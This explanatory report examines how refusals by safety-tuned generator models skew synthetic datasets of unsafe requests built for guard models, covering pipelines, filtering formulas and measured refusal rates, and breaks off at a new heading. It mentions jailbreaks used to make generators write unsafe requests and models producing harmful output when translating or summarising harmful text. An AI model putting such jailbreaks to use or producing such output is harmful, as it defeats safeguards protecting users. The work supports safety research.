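# Generator refusals as a source of bias in synthetic datasets of unsafe requests

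## What synthetic unsafe-request datasets are and how they are made

A synthetic unsafe-request dataset is a collection of unsafe requests written by a language model, called the generator, instead of by people. Unsafe requests are messages that a safe AI assistant should decline or handle with care, such as requests for help with fraud, weapons or self-harm. Developers use these datasets to train and test the safeguards around chatbots, and some want hundreds of thousands of examples, more than they can easily pay people to write.

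Most convenient generators have been trained to refuse harmful requests. When a developer asks such a model to write unsafe requests, it may refuse or write vaguer and milder ones than the developer wanted. The resulting dataset then has too few requests in some areas, or overly mild ones, and readers can seldom tell from the finished file which areas are affected.

### Who uses them

Much of the demand for these datasets comes from guard models, which are classifiers that label requests to an assistant, or its replies, as safe or unsafe so that an application can block, log or reroute them. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of guard models from IBM. Training a guard model takes many labelled examples of both safe and unsafe text. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) reports using more than 1.19 million for the Qwen team's model, a mixture of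 human-annotated and synthetic material. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes a guard model trained entirely on synthetic data.

Other developers train the assistant itself to decline unsafe requests, using datasets that pair each request with a refusal. These datasets can be fairly small. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) uses about 5,000 harmful instructions in this way, and *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) describes asking OpenAI's GPT-5 for 6,000.

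Testing also needs unsafe requests, and they have to meet fairly strict criteria. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a benchmark built on 440 unsafe instructions, tests whether assistants refuse. Its guidelines exclude prompts that a model could answer safely, because an assistant that answers one has done nothing wrong. They also prefer specific unsafe intentions to vague ones. A generator that hedges will tend to write requests that don't meet these criteria.

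### From a list of harms to a trained classifier

Pipelines differ in detail but follow a fairly stable order. The developer first lists the categories of harm that the dataset must cover and usually splits each of them further. Padhi and colleagues started with four (privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses), divided these into 13, and divided the 13 into finer topics. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on Astroware AI's open guard model, describes 2,940 subcategories, 2,416 of them on the harmful side. Nothing can go missing at this stage because no model has written anything yet, but the fineness of the list affects how visible a later loss will be. If one of those 2,416 subcategories came out empty, the harmful part of the dataset would shrink by only about 0.04 per cent on average, and a developer would notice only by counting by subcategory, as HaloGuard's did.

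The generator then receives an instruction, typically a template with blanks for the category, its description and the number of requests wanted. Padhi and colleagues asked two open Mixtral models for five requests at a time on each topic, as specific and realistic as possible. Some instructions include more material. For the games platform Roblox, *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) describes giving the generator a whole policy document covering every safety category. The Qwen team added keywords for each category and seeds, which are existing requests used as examples. All of these instructions name the harm explicitly, which may affect how a safety-tuned generator responds.

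The developer then runs the template many times and collects the outputs. Some are usable requests. Some are hard refusals, in which the generator openly declines. Others are softened requests, which are vaguer, milder or less realistic than the instruction called for. The yield is the share of attempts in a category that produce usable requests. Low yields can also have other causes, such as garbled formatting or a small model failing to follow the instruction. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which used 74 open models as generators, reports that each produced a "model-dependent number" of paired risky and benign examples, a phrase that does not specify why the numbers differed.

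Cleaning removes hard refusals from the dataset. A simple script can search for stock phrases of apology and delete the outputs that contain them. Without such a script, duplicate removal may still delete many of them, because refusals closely resemble one another. Duplicate removal also deletes genuine requests. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) had an uncensored model, trained to comply with everything, write 100 questions in each of ten categories. They kept 50 per category after discarding repetitive and low-quality ones, so they lost half the output even though the generator rarely refuses. When a generator does refuse, the size of the final dataset doesn't show how many outputs were lost to refusals and how many to other filtering, unless someone logs the two separately.

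Deleting a refusal is reasonable because it is not a request, but deleting every record of the attempt leaves a harmful gap in the dataset. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) formalises this as a "coverage gap", and its pipeline repairs failed generations instead of dropping the prompt. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes audit logs that keep the rejected records for later analysis.

A few refusals survive cleaning. HaloGuard used several large models to translate its English requests into other languages, and one of them responded to a harmful text with a refusal in Swahili. The filter searched for English phrases, so the refusal entered the data labelled as harmless. HaloGuard then switched to a filter that compares meaning. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the filter drops any text whose numbers are too close to those of 16 standard refusals. Refusals in other languages scored 0.85 to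 0.95 for similarity and genuine content scored 0.40 to 0.61, both well away from the cut-off of 0.72. Softened requests still get through, because any refusal filter would treat them as genuine content.

The examples are then labelled. The Qwen team took a vote among several of its own models and checked the result against a small human-annotated set. Padhi and colleagues sent about 2,000 of their synthetic prompt-reply pairs to human annotators, three per pair, whose list of categories included "AI Refusal". In a pipeline without such a category, a refusal may get the label of the instruction that produced it, so the classifier is trained on a refusal as an example of an unsafe request. If a request has been softened enough, a careful annotator will correctly mark it safe, and the dataset loses an unsafe example that the developer had planned for.

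Balancing a dataset's categories can remove the last visible sign that the generator produced too few requests in some of them. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) used GPT-4 and Google's Gemini to write requests, and its final dataset has exactly 100 per category, which doesn't show how many attempts each category took. If a category stays short, developers may upsample it by counting the same records more than once, which restores the quantity but not the variety. Uneven counts don't prove that the generator refused, either. *The Safety Operator* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to write 200 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts under fixed quotas, with 23 per cent for fraud and deception and 3 per cent for self-harm. An outsider who saw only the six self-harm pairs could not tell whether a quota or refusals had kept the number low.

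The last step is training, where the proportions of safe and unsafe examples affect how the guard model classifies requests. When the Qwen team doubled the share of safe examples, starting from an even split, the resulting model moved some borderline test cases from unsafe to safe. The team changed the mix deliberately and across the whole dataset, but refusals could change it by accident, and probably much more in some categories than in others.

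### How safety tuning produces refusals

A language model begins as a base model, which has been trained to continue text but not to follow or refuse instructions. Developers then train it on instructions paired with suitable replies, including harmful requests paired with refusals. They often add training on preferences. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic showed people two replies at a time and asked them to pick the more harmful one. They then trained a second model to predict those choices and used its scores to train the assistant further. A model that has had this kind of training is called safety-tuned.

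A safety-tuned model can learn something cruder than a policy. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small safety-tuned models on 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 harmful instructions. The most common five-word opening appeared in about 1 per cent of replies to ordinary instructions and over 20 per cent of replies to harmful ones. Half of the replies to harmful instructions from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct began with the same few words. The researchers also trained a model to answer harmful prompts with either one fixed refusal or one fixed sentence about something unrelated, and it learned either response within roughly 100 training steps. They conclude that such refusals depend on a coarse signal of harmfulness and only weakly on the rest of the prompt's meaning.

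This would help explain why generators refuse to write unsafe requests. An instruction to write twenty questions about fraud contains most of the same telltale words as a request for help committing fraud, so a model that responds to the coarse signal will refuse both. This is an inference, because the experiments used direct requests, not instructions to write them. They also used models of seven and eight billion parameters, and larger models may well draw finer distinctions. Such distinctions seem possible, because *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) finds that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from refusal. A model can therefore represent a topic as harmful and still comply, which is what a developer wants from a generator.

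### Writing a request and answering one

Writing an unsafe request is usually much less dangerous than fulfilling it, because the hazardous information, if there is any, comes in the answer. Asking how to forge a passport, for example, reveals nothing about how to do it. Chu and colleagues used their 500 questions only to obtain harmful answers. They had the uncensored model write five answers to each question, and a moderation tool judged 1,357 of the 2,500 answers harmful. Those 1,357 answers became their collection of harmful knowledge.

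Exceptions to this rule are not unusual. A user may paste in a partial procedure for making something dangerous and ask for the missing step, or supply malicious code and ask for a repair. A realistic imitation of such a request has to contain the procedure or the code, so its text is itself an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information. A request to sharpen a racist tirade contains the tirade, which can hurt the people who read it, including annotators. Some requests are also jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a safety-tuned model produce what it has learned to refuse. Padhi and colleagues had their generator rewrite plain harmful requests into disguised ones because a guard model must learn to catch them, but a file of disguises that work is also a tool for attackers. Chu and colleagues excluded sexual material involving children from their study.

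A generator's reluctance is therefore sometimes well placed, and a developer cannot assume that every model will refuse the same requests. In their main experiment, Chu and colleagues gave nine models harmless tasks, such as translating or summarising, to perform on harmful texts. Per text, Qwen3 produced harmful output in nearly four of the nine tasks on average, and Llama 3 in fewer than 0.2. On translation alone, the models produced harmful output just over half the time on average. HaloGuard's Swahili refusal was a similar case, since the model only had to translate an existing request. Composing a new request goes a step further, and these figures do not measure it, but they make it likely that the choice of generator matters a great deal.

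### How the problem arose

Early collections were made without a generator that refused requests. Ganguli and colleagues had 324 crowdworkers make 38,961 attempts to get harmful behaviour out of an assistant. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated the work at DeepMind in three stages: one model writes test questions, the chatbot under test replies, and a classifier picks out the offensive replies. Their generator was Gopher, a pretrained model with 280 billion parameters, and the paper does not mention training it to refuse. With a one-line prompt, it produced half a million questions, of which 18,444 (3.7 per cent) drew an offensive reply.

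Perez and colleagues wrote that a model with biases from its training data will favour some topics and groups over others, which limits the diversity of the tests. They generated hundreds of thousands of questions so that rare kinds would also appear. Generating more questions helps with kinds the generator seldom writes, but not with those it always refuses to write, because more sampling still produces none.

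By 2023, a safety-tuned model was the obvious choice of generator. GPT-4 could follow complicated instructions and write requests for a long list of categories, which base models do less reliably. *Do-Not-Answer* (2023) used GPT-4 to write questions for 61 types of harm, but it needed a workaround for the model's tendency to refuse, and some of the output was templates without specific content. Later projects have continued to use safety-tuned commercial assistants, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

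Developers have three main remedies. They can keep the safety-tuned generator and change the prompt, for instance to explain what the requests are for. They can switch to a generator that does not refuse, such as a base model, an uncensored model or a helpful-only model (one that a laboratory has trained to follow instructions but not to decline them). Or they can start from requests written by people, either using them unchanged or giving them to a generator as seeds.

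## How refusals change the mix of requests

A finished dataset contains only the requests that the generator agreed to write. If the generator refuses some kinds more often than others, the mix will differ from the one the developer planned. Surveys have a similar problem when people skip a question because of what their answer would be. *Estimation beyond Missing (Completely) at Random* (2024) gives the example of income surveys, where people near the bottom and top of the scale tend to respond least, so the responses over-represent middle incomes.

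### The share of each category

Suppose that a developer makes a share $q_c$ of all generation attempts in harm category $c$, and that the generator refuses a fraction $r_c$ of them. If nothing else removes requests, the category's yield is $1-r_c$, and its share of the dataset is

$$s_c = \frac{q_c(1-r_c)}{\sum_k q_k(1-r_k)}$$

The denominator is a sum over all categories and equals the project's overall yield. A category's share therefore grows if its yield is above the overall yield and shrinks if it is below. A generator that refused half of the attempts in every category would halve the dataset without changing the mix.

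In *CasualSynth*, Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this for pipelines that discard failed outputs. An item's probability in the kept data is proportional to its intended probability times its chance of success, so the kept data follow the intended distribution only if every item has the same chance of success. The failures they study are texts that contradict the facts the model was told to include, but the same algebra applies to refusals.

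The figures in this table are invented. The developer makes 1,000 attempts in each of four categories, so every $q_c$ is 25 per cent.

| Category | Refusal rate | Requests from 1,000 attempts | Share of dataset | Attempts needed for 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 5% | 950 | 46.3% | 1,053 |
| Hate | 60% | 400 | 19.5% | 2,500 |
| Self-harm | 40% | 600 | 29.3% | 1,667 |
| Sexual content | 90% | 100 | 4.9% | 10,000 |

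The 4,000 attempts produce 2,050 requests (about 51 per cent). Self-harm loses 400 of its 1,000 attempts but still makes up more than its planned quarter of the dataset, because the other categories lose more on average. A category's share of the dataset is therefore a poor guide to how often the generator refused to write requests in that category.

A small change in the refusal rate affects a category's share most when the rate is already high. If the refusal rate for sexual content rose from 90 to 95 per cent, its share would fall by about half, to 2.5 per cent. The same five-point rise for fraud, from 5 to 10 per cent, would reduce its share only from 46.3 to 45 per cent.

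Total variation distance is one measure of the overall shift. It is the fraction of the dataset that would have to change category to restore the planned mix, about 26 per cent in the invented example.

The skew in real datasets can be much smaller. For *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had eight models write short monologues in which a character gives favourable or hostile views of one of 34 identity groups. The monologues are training data for hate-speech detectors, not requests to an assistant, but the selection works in the same way. Each model received the same 155,380 prompts, for a total of 36,560 attempts per group across the models. The researchers kept the fewest monologues about Jews (20,461, or 56 per cent of attempts) and the most about men (25,961, or 71 per cent). They attribute the differences between groups to refusals. By the measure just described, only about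 2.6 per cent of the monologues would have to change group to make the groups equal in size.

The mix of generators shifted much more, by about 19 per cent on the same measure. Equal attempts should have given each model 12.5 per cent of the monologues, but Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which rarely refused, supplied 19.5 per cent and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku supplied 2.4 per cent. Using eight models probably helped to keep the groups even, because the more compliant ones wrote about every group. A project with a single cautious generator would lack that protection, though its dataset would not lean towards the style of the models that refuse least.

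These distances all measure how far a dataset is from the developer's plan. That plan may not match what real users ask, so refusals could accidentally move a dataset closer to real use, but the resulting mix would still be unplanned.

### Why equal quotas hide the problem

Many developers want the same number of requests in each category, and they can get it by generating until every category is full. In the invented example, reaching 1,000 requests per category takes about 15,220 attempts, roughly two-thirds of them for sexual content.

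This corrects the shares, so a classifier trained on the result will see as much sexual content as fraud. But the dataset doesn't show how many attempts each category took, which was the only sign of the different refusal rates. Each category also still contains only requests that the generator was willing to write.

A second formula describes what happens inside a category. Let $x$ stand for a particular kind of request, $p(x \mid c)$ for the share of attempts in category $c$ that would produce that kind if the generator never refused, and $r(x)$ for the generator's refusal rate on it. By Bayes' rule, the share of that kind among the kept requests is

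$$p(x \mid c, \text{kept}) = \frac{p(x \mid c)\,(1-r(x))}{1-r_c}$$

Here $r_c$ is the average of $r(x)$ over the category. The number of attempts does not appear in the formula, so making more attempts enlarges the category without changing the proportions inside it.

Suppose the attempts at sexual content are split equally between two kinds. The generator refuses 80 per cent of the first kind and all of the second, which averages to the 90 per cent in the table. Filling the quota takes 10,000 attempts, 5,000 of each kind. All 1,000 resulting requests are of the first kind, so the category meets its quota but is missing half of what the developer meant by "sexual content".

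The result is nearly as bad if the generator occasionally complies. If it refused 99 per cent of the time for the second half, that half would supply about 48 of the 1,000 requests instead of the intended 500. A developer who read a sample would find a few of these and might reasonably conclude that the dataset covered the category.

Retrying a refused item works differently from topping up with new ones. If the generator refuses an item with the same probability $r$ on every try, the chance of getting it at least once in $K$ tries is $1-r^K$. After ten tries each, the developer would have about 89 per cent of the items with an 80 per cent refusal rate, but under 10 per cent of those with a 99 per cent rate. With enough tries, both figures approach 100 per cent and the planned mix returns, except that items the generator always refuses will still be missing.

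Cheng and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their method, provided that every item has at least some minimum chance of success on the first try and that later tries are no less likely to succeed. They add that for very unusual items this chance may be "astronomically small", in which case the guarantee has little practical value. In their experiment on a patient-monitoring benchmark, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model succeeded on the first try with 82 per cent of typical cases and 18 per cent of atypical ones. After up to ten tries, with feedback on each error, the rates were 99 and 88 per cent. These results are encouraging for mistakes that a model can correct once they are pointed out, but refusals may well be harder to overcome. If the developer sets the generator to give the same output to the same prompt every time, repeating the prompt unchanged will not help.

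Developers can measure only part of this selection. In the income example, researchers had social security records of earnings even for people who had not answered the survey. A developer who logs every attempt has a similar record of the categories requested, because the instruction includes the category even when the generator refuses. There is usually no record of what refusals removed within a category, since nobody knows what the generator would have written.

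Finer instructions can reveal some of these differences. If the developer had split sexual content into its two halves before generation, the log would have shown yields of 20 per cent and zero, though differences within each half would have stayed hidden. Reweighting makes some of the remaining requests count for more, so it cannot restore a kind of request that is missing entirely.

### Equal quotas in practice

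*Chinese Harm-Bench* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a real pipeline of this kind, built to train small models to sort Chinese social-media posts into six categories: gambling, pornography, abuse, fraud, illicit advertising and no violation. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the training posts, which again are not requests to an assistant. Each instruction specified the post's author (by age, sex, occupation and education), a platform, a length, the rule to break and sometimes a way of disguising forbidden words. The researchers removed duplicates, used a keyword list to remove refusals and generic non-answers, and then sampled 3,000 posts from each category.

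The paper does not report how many refusals were removed or how many attempts each category needed. This is not evidence of a gap, since GPT-4o may have refused rarely or about equally often in every category, and equal counts fit either case. Refusals do not affect the benchmark itself, because its 6,000 test items are real violating posts from a large Chinese platform and harmless texts from an existing Chinese dataset.

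The researchers also repeated the training with posts written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. If GPT-4o had left out important kinds of pornographic post, a generator that refused less often might have improved detection of pornography. All five trained models scored higher on pornography with the DeepSeek posts, but only by one to three points on F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines the share of violations a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. On illicit advertising, four of the five scored lower, by between 1 and 21 points, and one stayed the same. The two generators differ in too many ways for these results to show whether refusals had an effect.

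The keyword list can also remove realistic examples that aren't refusals. Besides stock apologies, it contains ordinary words such as "illegal" and "harmful", and the Chinese for "lawful" and "compliant". Swindlers often assure their victims that an offer is lawful, so a realistic fraud post could easily match the list and be discarded. The paper gives no count of such losses, which may be small. For a pipeline like this one, $1-r(x)$ in the formula should be the chance that the generator writes the example and the filter keeps it.

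*PersonaHate* also ends with equal quotas, and its final counts can be misleading about which groups the generators refused most often to write about. Zhang and colleagues sampled up to 1,000 hateful and 1,000 non-hateful monologues for each of the 34 groups. Only two groups fell short: atheists, with 872 hateful monologues, and heterosexual people, with 854. Both kept more of their attempts than the average group, but the judging models labelled few of the surviving monologues hateful. The group with the largest losses, Jews, still had 5,515 hateful monologues to choose from and filled its quota.

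Those group totals combine favourable and hostile prompts, so they may hide selection of the second kind. A group could keep nearly all of its favourable monologues, lose a large share of its hostile ones and still have an unremarkable total.

### Provider blocks and stray refusals

A request can be missing because of a separate filter rather than a refusal by the model. A company that offers a model as an online service may use such a filter to block an instruction before the model receives it or to withhold the output afterwards. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies how models refuse, excludes these "service-level API refusals" because they contain no explanation written by the model.

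A block affects the dataset's mix in the same way as a refusal, and the formulas hold if $r_c$ includes both. Logs need to record the two separately because they call for different responses. Rewording an instruction to reassure the model may not help if the provider's filter blocked it, and a developer who switches to another model from the same provider may run into the same filter. Blocks can also arrive as error messages, which a script might count as technical faults.

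A refusal that slips into the dataset as if it were a request causes the opposite error, because the developer counts a failed attempt as a success. HaloGuard's Swahili refusal was a single case, but the number of such records can grow quickly in categories with high refusal rates. If a filter misses a fraction $m$ of the refusals, their share of the category's records is

$$\frac{m\,r_c}{1-r_c+m\,r_c}$$

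In the invented example, suppose that the filter misses 5 per cent of refusals in every category. Refusals would then make up about 0.3 per cent of the fraud records but 31 per cent of the sexual-content records, where 45 missed refusals would be mixed with only 100 genuine requests. Topping up the sexual-content category to 1,000 records would leave this proportion unchanged. It would also take about 6,900 attempts instead of 10,000, so the category would look easier to fill than it was.

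The number of refusals a filter misses depends partly on how the generator words them. Zhang and colleagues filtered outputs by keyword, then ran a second filter for subtler signs of refusal, such as disclaimers added to an otherwise compliant monologue or a discussion of hate speech in the abstract. The second filter marked a further 8.6 per cent of outputs as implicit refusals. The rate was 14 per cent for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.1 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, although both models failed to produce a valid monologue for about four-fifths of their prompts or more. Gemini apparently refused in phrases that the first filter recognised. The researchers give the same total of 791,283 monologues before and after the second filter, so the group counts above may still include some implicit refusals.

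Developers can also try to prevent such mixed outputs. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* instructed GPT-4 and Gemini to leave out disclaimers, moral framing and references to safety rules. This may produce cleaner requests, but it also removes some of the wording that a filter could use to recognise a reluctant output.

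## How often generators refuse, and in which categories

The formulas above require refusal rates, but many projects publish only their finished datasets, so much of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as writing toxic posts or answering harmful questions. These tasks show which categories models refuse and how widely models differ, but a developer could not use the rates directly in the formulas.

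### Writing toxic text

*ToxiLab* (Hui, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measured how well open models write toxic text for training content filters. It started from five human-labelled datasets: hate speech, sexual content, violence, self-harm and political text about public figures. Each had roughly 3,000 to 11,000 harmful examples, a similar number of harmless ones and a separate test set of 2,500.

In the first stage, the researchers prompted models with a role, a set of requirements and a few examples to imitate. They tried seven models from six families, with GPT-4 for comparison, and published success rates for two of the five categories.

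| Model | Political text | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | at least 85% | at least 85% |
| Vicuna-13B | at least 70% | at least 85% |
| Llama-13B | at least 85% | at most 10% |
| Llama-7B | at least 65% | at most 10% |
| Bloom-7B | at least 60% | at most 10% |
| Falcon-7B | at least 60% | at most 30% |
| Gemma-7B | at least 50% | declined to answer |

These differences are large enough to distort a dataset badly. If a developer used Llama-13B and made equal numbers of attempts at hateful and political texts, hate speech would make up at most 10.5 per cent of the dataset instead of half. Collecting 1,000 hateful texts would take at least 10,000 attempts, compared with fewer than 1,200 for 1,000 political texts. With Mistral, hate speech would make up between 46 and 54 per cent of the dataset.

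The success rate is the share of outputs that were valid examples, so failures other than refusals also lower it. Only Gemma's entry records an outright refusal. Hui and colleagues attribute frequent refusals by both Gemma and Bloom to safety training. That explanation is doubtful for Bloom if they used the original release, which was a base model.

Vicuna is a Llama model trained further on chatbot conversations. It wrote hate speech at least 85 per cent of the time, compared with at most 10 per cent for the two Llama models. This suggests that a generator's later training affects its yield more than the base model does. Vicuna may also have written political text less often than hate speech, so the order of difficulty isn't necessarily the same for every model.

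The researchers tried changing the examples and the level of detail in their prompts, with limited success. They then trained Mistral and Vicuna further on 3,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless texts, and reported results for Mistral. Both models had already written hate speech readily, so this second stage doesn't show whether the same training would have made Gemma or the Llama models comply. The published results also don't include success rates after this training.

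They do include the performance of a small classifier trained with the generated text. After the researchers trained Mistral on a mixture of hateful, violent and sexual text, the classifier's F1 score rose from 53 to 84 for sexual content and from 61 to 67 for hate speech, and it barely changed for violence. Self-harm was not in the mixture, and its score fell slightly, from 56 to 54. It reached 79 only when the researchers added examples written by a GPT model to the mixture.

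Training on a single category was less reliable. Every version of Mistral fine-tuned only on hate speech led to a worse hate-speech classifier than the original Mistral did, although the paper describes the fine-tuned models as consistently better. The fine-tuned models also made some odd errors, such as a sample in which the speaker says they want to insult someone but insists on staying polite.

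The comparison with GPT-4 is hard to use. *ToxiLab* gives GPT-4's F1 score for sexual content as 62.8 in one table and 59.1 in another. The higher score and the accuracy beside it are identical to GPT-4's results for hate speech, so the higher score is probably a copying error. The best fine-tuned Mistral scores higher than both figures. *ToxiLab* reports no success rate for GPT-4, and how often it refused can't be inferred from its classifier scores.

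### Writing unsafe requests

In *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) built a large collection of unsafe requests as material for a benchmark. They chose GPT-3.5 Turbo as the generator because it had shown weak defences and rarely refused in earlier tests. They also used a known jailbreak. The model wrote 20 requests at a time for a named category. Meta's guard model, Llama Guard 4, then checked that each request was harmful and assigned its final category.

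Eight of the 12 categories have exactly 3,000 requests, which looks like a cap. These eight include child sexual exploitation, hate and self-harm. Sexual content and intellectual property fall just short. The only large shortfalls are in privacy, with 1,515 requests, and specialised advice, with 580. Specialised advice covers financial, medical and legal questions, which are unlikely to be the ones a model is most reluctant to write. More likely, Llama Guard classified many of these requests as harmless and rejected them or moved them to other categories.

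The collection shows that an older model with a jailbreak can fill the most sensitive categories, but not what the same model would have written without one. HarmAug, a method for generating extra training requests for guard models, had a success rate of only 13 per cent without a jailbreak.

Newer models will write at least some unsafe requests, as Claude Opus 4.6 did for *The Safety Operator*. The evidence here for frontier models of 2026 is indirect, because none of it measures how often they refuse to write requests in each category.

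### Answering harmful questions

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* reports how often models refuse to answer requests. A model that refuses to explain money laundering might still write a question about it, so these rates may overstate how often the same model would refuse as a generator.

The researchers sent 200 harmful prompts to 12 models and repeated the test on four of them with a reasoning mode switched on, for 16 configurations in total. The models refused 77 per cent of the time overall, including about 95 per cent of the time for violent crime, 92 per cent for sex-related crime and 91 per cent for self-harm, but only 47 per cent for specialised advice. Averaging the published rates across the configurations gives refusal rates of about 78 per cent for hate, 77 per cent for child sexual exploitation and 71 per cent for sexual content.

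The refusal rates behind these averages vary widely by model and category. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 17 per cent of the prompts about defamation and 92 per cent of those about violent crime. GPT-4o declined half of the prompts about elections, and GPT-5 declined all of them. Upgrading from GPT-4o to GPT-5 alone might therefore make election requests much harder for a developer to generate. Switching on reasoning changed the overall refusal rate by at most 1.5 percentage points.

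Most categories had only 10 to 25 prompts, so a single reply could shift a model's rate by four to ten points. Claude Opus 4.6's rate for indiscriminate weapons was 50 per cent, far below its rate for most other categories, but this figure is based on about ten prompts and may not be typical.

Ren and colleagues tested refusal by giving models a milder task, which was to describe pictures of harmful requests without carrying the requests out. They turned 100 requests from each of their 12 categories into pictures of text and gave them to 18 vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. GPT-4.1 refused 70 per cent of the time, while GPT-5 refused 3 per cent of the time. When the pictures contained harmless text, all but one of the models refused less than 2 per cent of the time.

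Child sexual exploitation and self-harm raised the refusal rate most in nearly all model families. Weapons, violent crime and sex-related crime raised it less. Within the GPT-5 family, the refusal rate was 7 per cent for child sexual exploitation, 25 per cent for self-harm, and close to zero for privacy and intellectual property.

The GPT-5 refusal figures include replies that described the picture and added a warning. Excluding those replies reduces the overall rate of the smallest model, GPT-5-Nano, from 14.5 to 1.6 per cent, but GPT-4.1's rate hardly changes. A developer collecting requests may be able to use one that comes with a warning by removing the warning, but a flat refusal provides no request to use.

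Confusion about the task can also cause refusals. Given one harmless picture, GPT-4.1 tried to follow the instruction written in it instead of describing the picture. A generator could similarly mistake an instruction to write a request for the request itself.

Presentation also affected the results, so even a single model does not have one fixed refusal rate for a category. Translating the text in the pictures into Chinese reduced GPT-5-Nano's rate of direct answers from 86 to 62 per cent. Adding visual noise to the background raised GPT-4.1's refusal rate from 70 to 82 per cent.

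### Why the rankings differ

The two studies' results differ most clearly on child sexual exploitation. It was one of the two strongest triggers of refusal in the picture test, but models answering questions refused requests about it less often than requests about violent crime, self-harm or privacy.

The choice of prompts may explain much of this. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, 17 of the 25 prompts in the category came from real conversations with chatbots, and a guard model labeled them. Some may have been ambiguous or milder than their label. Ren and colleagues told their generator to write requests that a language model would reject, which probably made the requests more blatant.

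Provider filters may also have lowered some refusal rates. The category rates exclude provider blocks, which affected 9.5 per cent of prompts for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. If the filters caught the most flagrant prompts about child sexual exploitation, the models would have received only the milder ones. Filtering cannot fully explain the low rates, however, because the Qwen models had no such blocks and still declined only 60 to 64 per cent of prompts in this category.

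The way refusals are counted can also distort comparisons, particularly between older and newer models. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90 per cent of their refusals. By early 2026, the figure was between 0 and 4 per cent. A script that identified refusals by their apologies would therefore show refusals nearly disappearing, even if the models refused just as often.

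Newer refusal wording can be harder to detect in other ways too. Across all the models, 39 per cent of refusals supplied other substantive content instead of what the user wanted. A generator that did the same might return a harmless request, which a refusal filter would miss, as it would any other softened request.

### What real users ask about

A low yield matters more in a category that users often ask about. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* offers some evidence of which categories those are, because 68 of its 200 prompts came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The researchers began with 19,829 English prompts, taken from the collection, that two separate classifiers had flagged as unsafe. Hate, sexual content and child sexual exploitation made up so much of this pool that the researchers limited every category to 25 prompts in the final set. Even with the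 limit, those three categories supplied 46 of the 68 real prompts.

Some of the categories that generators resist are also ones that real users raise. Hate speech was the category that most of the models in ToxiLab struggled to write, and child sexual exploitation was one of the strongest triggers of refusal in the picture test. A guard model trained on data from such a generator could have too few examples in categories where it will often need them.

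The pool probably exaggerates how much these three categories dominate. It includes only prompts flagged by OpenAI's moderation system, whose categories centre on harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Questions about fraud or privacy could easily have gone unflagged. The pool is therefore better evidence that people ask about the three categories than of how often they do so compared with fraud.

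### Harmless tasks with harmful material

A generator has to handle harmful material for an acceptable purpose. The experiment by Chu and colleagues is similar in one respect, because its nine tasks were harmless and only the supplied text was harmful. Models often did not decline these tasks, although they should have if they objected to the material itself.

Harmful output was much more common for some categories of text than for others. Across the nine models, a text containing graphic violence led to harmful output in an average of 4.8 of the nine tasks, compared with 3.5 for sexual text and 0.9 for hate. The gap between categories could be wider for individual models. Gemini-3-Pro produced harmful output in about six of the nine tasks when the text was violent, and in 0.6 when it contained instructions for self-harm. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 7.3 and 2.9.

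These are counts of harmful outputs, so a low number may reflect refusals, harmless completions of the task, or harm missed by OpenAI's moderation tool, which labelled the outputs. In a check on 600 outputs, the comparable guard models agreed with human annotators about 80 per cent of the time, and the researchers chose OpenAI's tool partly for its speed. For later experiments that varied the length and make-up of the texts, they considered such tools too inaccurate and used human annotators.

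Vicuna's seven-billion-parameter version produced harmful output in only 1.4 of the nine tasks when the text was hateful, compared with 6.4 when it was sexual. In *ToxiLab*, the larger Vicuna wrote valid hate speech at least 85 per cent of the time. The difference in size may matter, but the tasks and definitions of success also differ too much for either result for hate to be used in place of the other.

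The rate of harmful output depended as much on the task as on the category. It was 40 per cent for summarising, about half for translation, and only 7 per cent for writing new posts about an invented ethnic group on the same topic as the supplied text. Writing new posts is closer to a generator's work than translation is, because the model has to compose something new. The low rate could mean that models resist composing harmful text more than they resist reworking it, but some of the supplied topics may have led to harmless posts.

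Chu and colleagues also tested whether telling models to perform a safety check first would change their responses, using the translation task and 94 hateful texts. The instruction substantially reduced harmful output, so some of the earlier compliance evidently occurred because the models had not applied a check they were able to make. A generator prompt that includes a long safety policy, like the one in Roblox's pipeline, might similarly lead the model to apply the policy to its own output and so lower the yield, but the experiment did not test this.

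Newer models were not consistently stricter. GPT-5.2 produced harmful output in an average of 3.2 of the nine tasks, compared with 1.9 for the older GPT-4 Turbo. Results also changed between dated versions of the same model. The January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 0.4 more harmful outputs per text than the version before it. A developer who measures a generator's yields would need to measure them again after an update, even if the model's name stays the same.

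## Softened requests, and what gaps do to trained models

A softened request stays in the dataset as an ordinary record and can mislead the model trained on it, while a refused request only leaves a gap.

### How a request can miss its target

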